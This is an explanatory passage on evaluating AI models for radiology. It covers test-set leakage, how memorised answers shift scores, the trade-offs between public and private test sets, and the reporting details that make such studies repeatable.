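A score on an unchanged test set can mean something different for a later model, because that model may have trained on the test set. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where an image may already appear with its diagnosis, as on Radiopaedia. Benchmark makers often post the questions and answers for others to use, and papers about the benchmark print examples.

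Wu and colleagues used only cases posted in 2023, a sensible precaution for GPT-4V, which OpenAI had finished training in 2022. This precaution works only if the cases first appeared after the model's training data ended. The training data for GPT-4 Turbo, released a month after the study, ran to April 2023 and may have included cases from the first months of that year. In October 2023, Wu and colleagues also published the reference answers and put the images in a public repository, so a current model may have trained on the cases, the answers and the discussion of GPT-4V's mistakes.

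Naming the dataset in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score when it was given no images, so leakage doesn't have to involve memorising whole questions. Asadi and colleagues named the dataset in their standard prompts for all six benchmarks. Another team using neutral wording could therefore get lower text-only scores from the same model and wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

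The effect of memorised answers on a score is easy to calculate. If a model would get a proportion *a* of new questions right and has memorised the answers to a proportion *m* of the test, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that would score 60 per cent without memorisation scores 64 per cent if it has memorised a tenth of the test. This difference can change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it is too small to make a model that reads images poorly look like one that reads them well.

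### Public and private test sets

Asadi and colleagues recommend private test sets, or sets that their makers keep updating. A private set is much less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Experts could correct VQA-RAD because its questions and answers were public. If a private set lists the wrong diagnosis for one case in ten, a model that reads every scan correctly will score about 90 per cent, and outsiders won't be able to tell that the lost marks come from errors in the answer key.

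A gap between public and private scores is hard to interpret, as Mercor's results show. Its five models averaged 79 per cent on the public MedXpertQA-MM questions and between 61 and 65 per cent on 200 private ones. By the formula above, memorisation alone could explain the gap only if the models had memorised more than 40 per cent of the public answers. The private questions may be harder, but readers would need to see them to judge.

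Keeping a test set private also doesn't remove patterns that its questions share with public ones. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions was tested on a private set, so the clues it had learned from the public questions evidently carried over. Makers of a private set also need to test models on it without the images.

A private test set is better for comparing new models if independent specialists can inspect it and its makers publish a representative sample. Public sets are more useful for finding out why a model fails, because anyone can examine the image and challenge the answer. The makers of a private set can publish it once they have replaced it, so that others can check the old scores.

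### What a report needs to record

Medical journals already use checklists for AI studies. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, and TRIPOD-AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 paper on radiology, explains that neither fully suits language models because the same input can produce different outputs and the training data are so vast that they may overlap with the test data. Two newer guidelines fit better. TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD to language models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

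The table applies the details that matter most for a repeat to one case study and one benchmark study.

| Detail | Wu and colleagues (cases) | Asadi and colleagues (benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Website, with no version number | Dated names for the Claude models, but only general names for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Settings | Controlled by the website | Temperature and reasoning effort |
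| Prompts | Printed with each case; wording varied | Printed in full for each benchmark |
| Repeated runs | At least four boxes per localisation task | 200 per image type in the diagnosis test; single scores for benchmarks |
| Refusals | Mentioned but not counted | Grouped with empty replies and reports of a missing image in the diagnosis test |
| Test items | Public images and reference answers | Mostly public benchmarks, plus one private test set |
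| Protection against leakage | Only radiology cases posted in 2023 | Text-only model older than its benchmark; no such protection for the large models |
| Scoring | Coloured marks beside each reply | Answer keys; GPT-5 as judge for invented images, with its prompt printed |

Wu and colleagues recorded individual answers more fully, while Asadi and colleagues better documented how they obtained theirs. Both teams depended on models that companies can withdraw. Asadi and colleagues also used one, GPT-5, to mark the answers, so once it is withdrawn, another team will have to count invented images with a different judge. Saving every raw reply would let that team mark the old and new answers by the same standard.

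Researchers can also test an open-weight model alongside the commercial ones and keep its files. If another team later gets the same score with those files, it has probably reproduced the images, prompts and marking correctly. A large difference in a commercial model's score is then more likely to come from the model or the company's hidden instructions.
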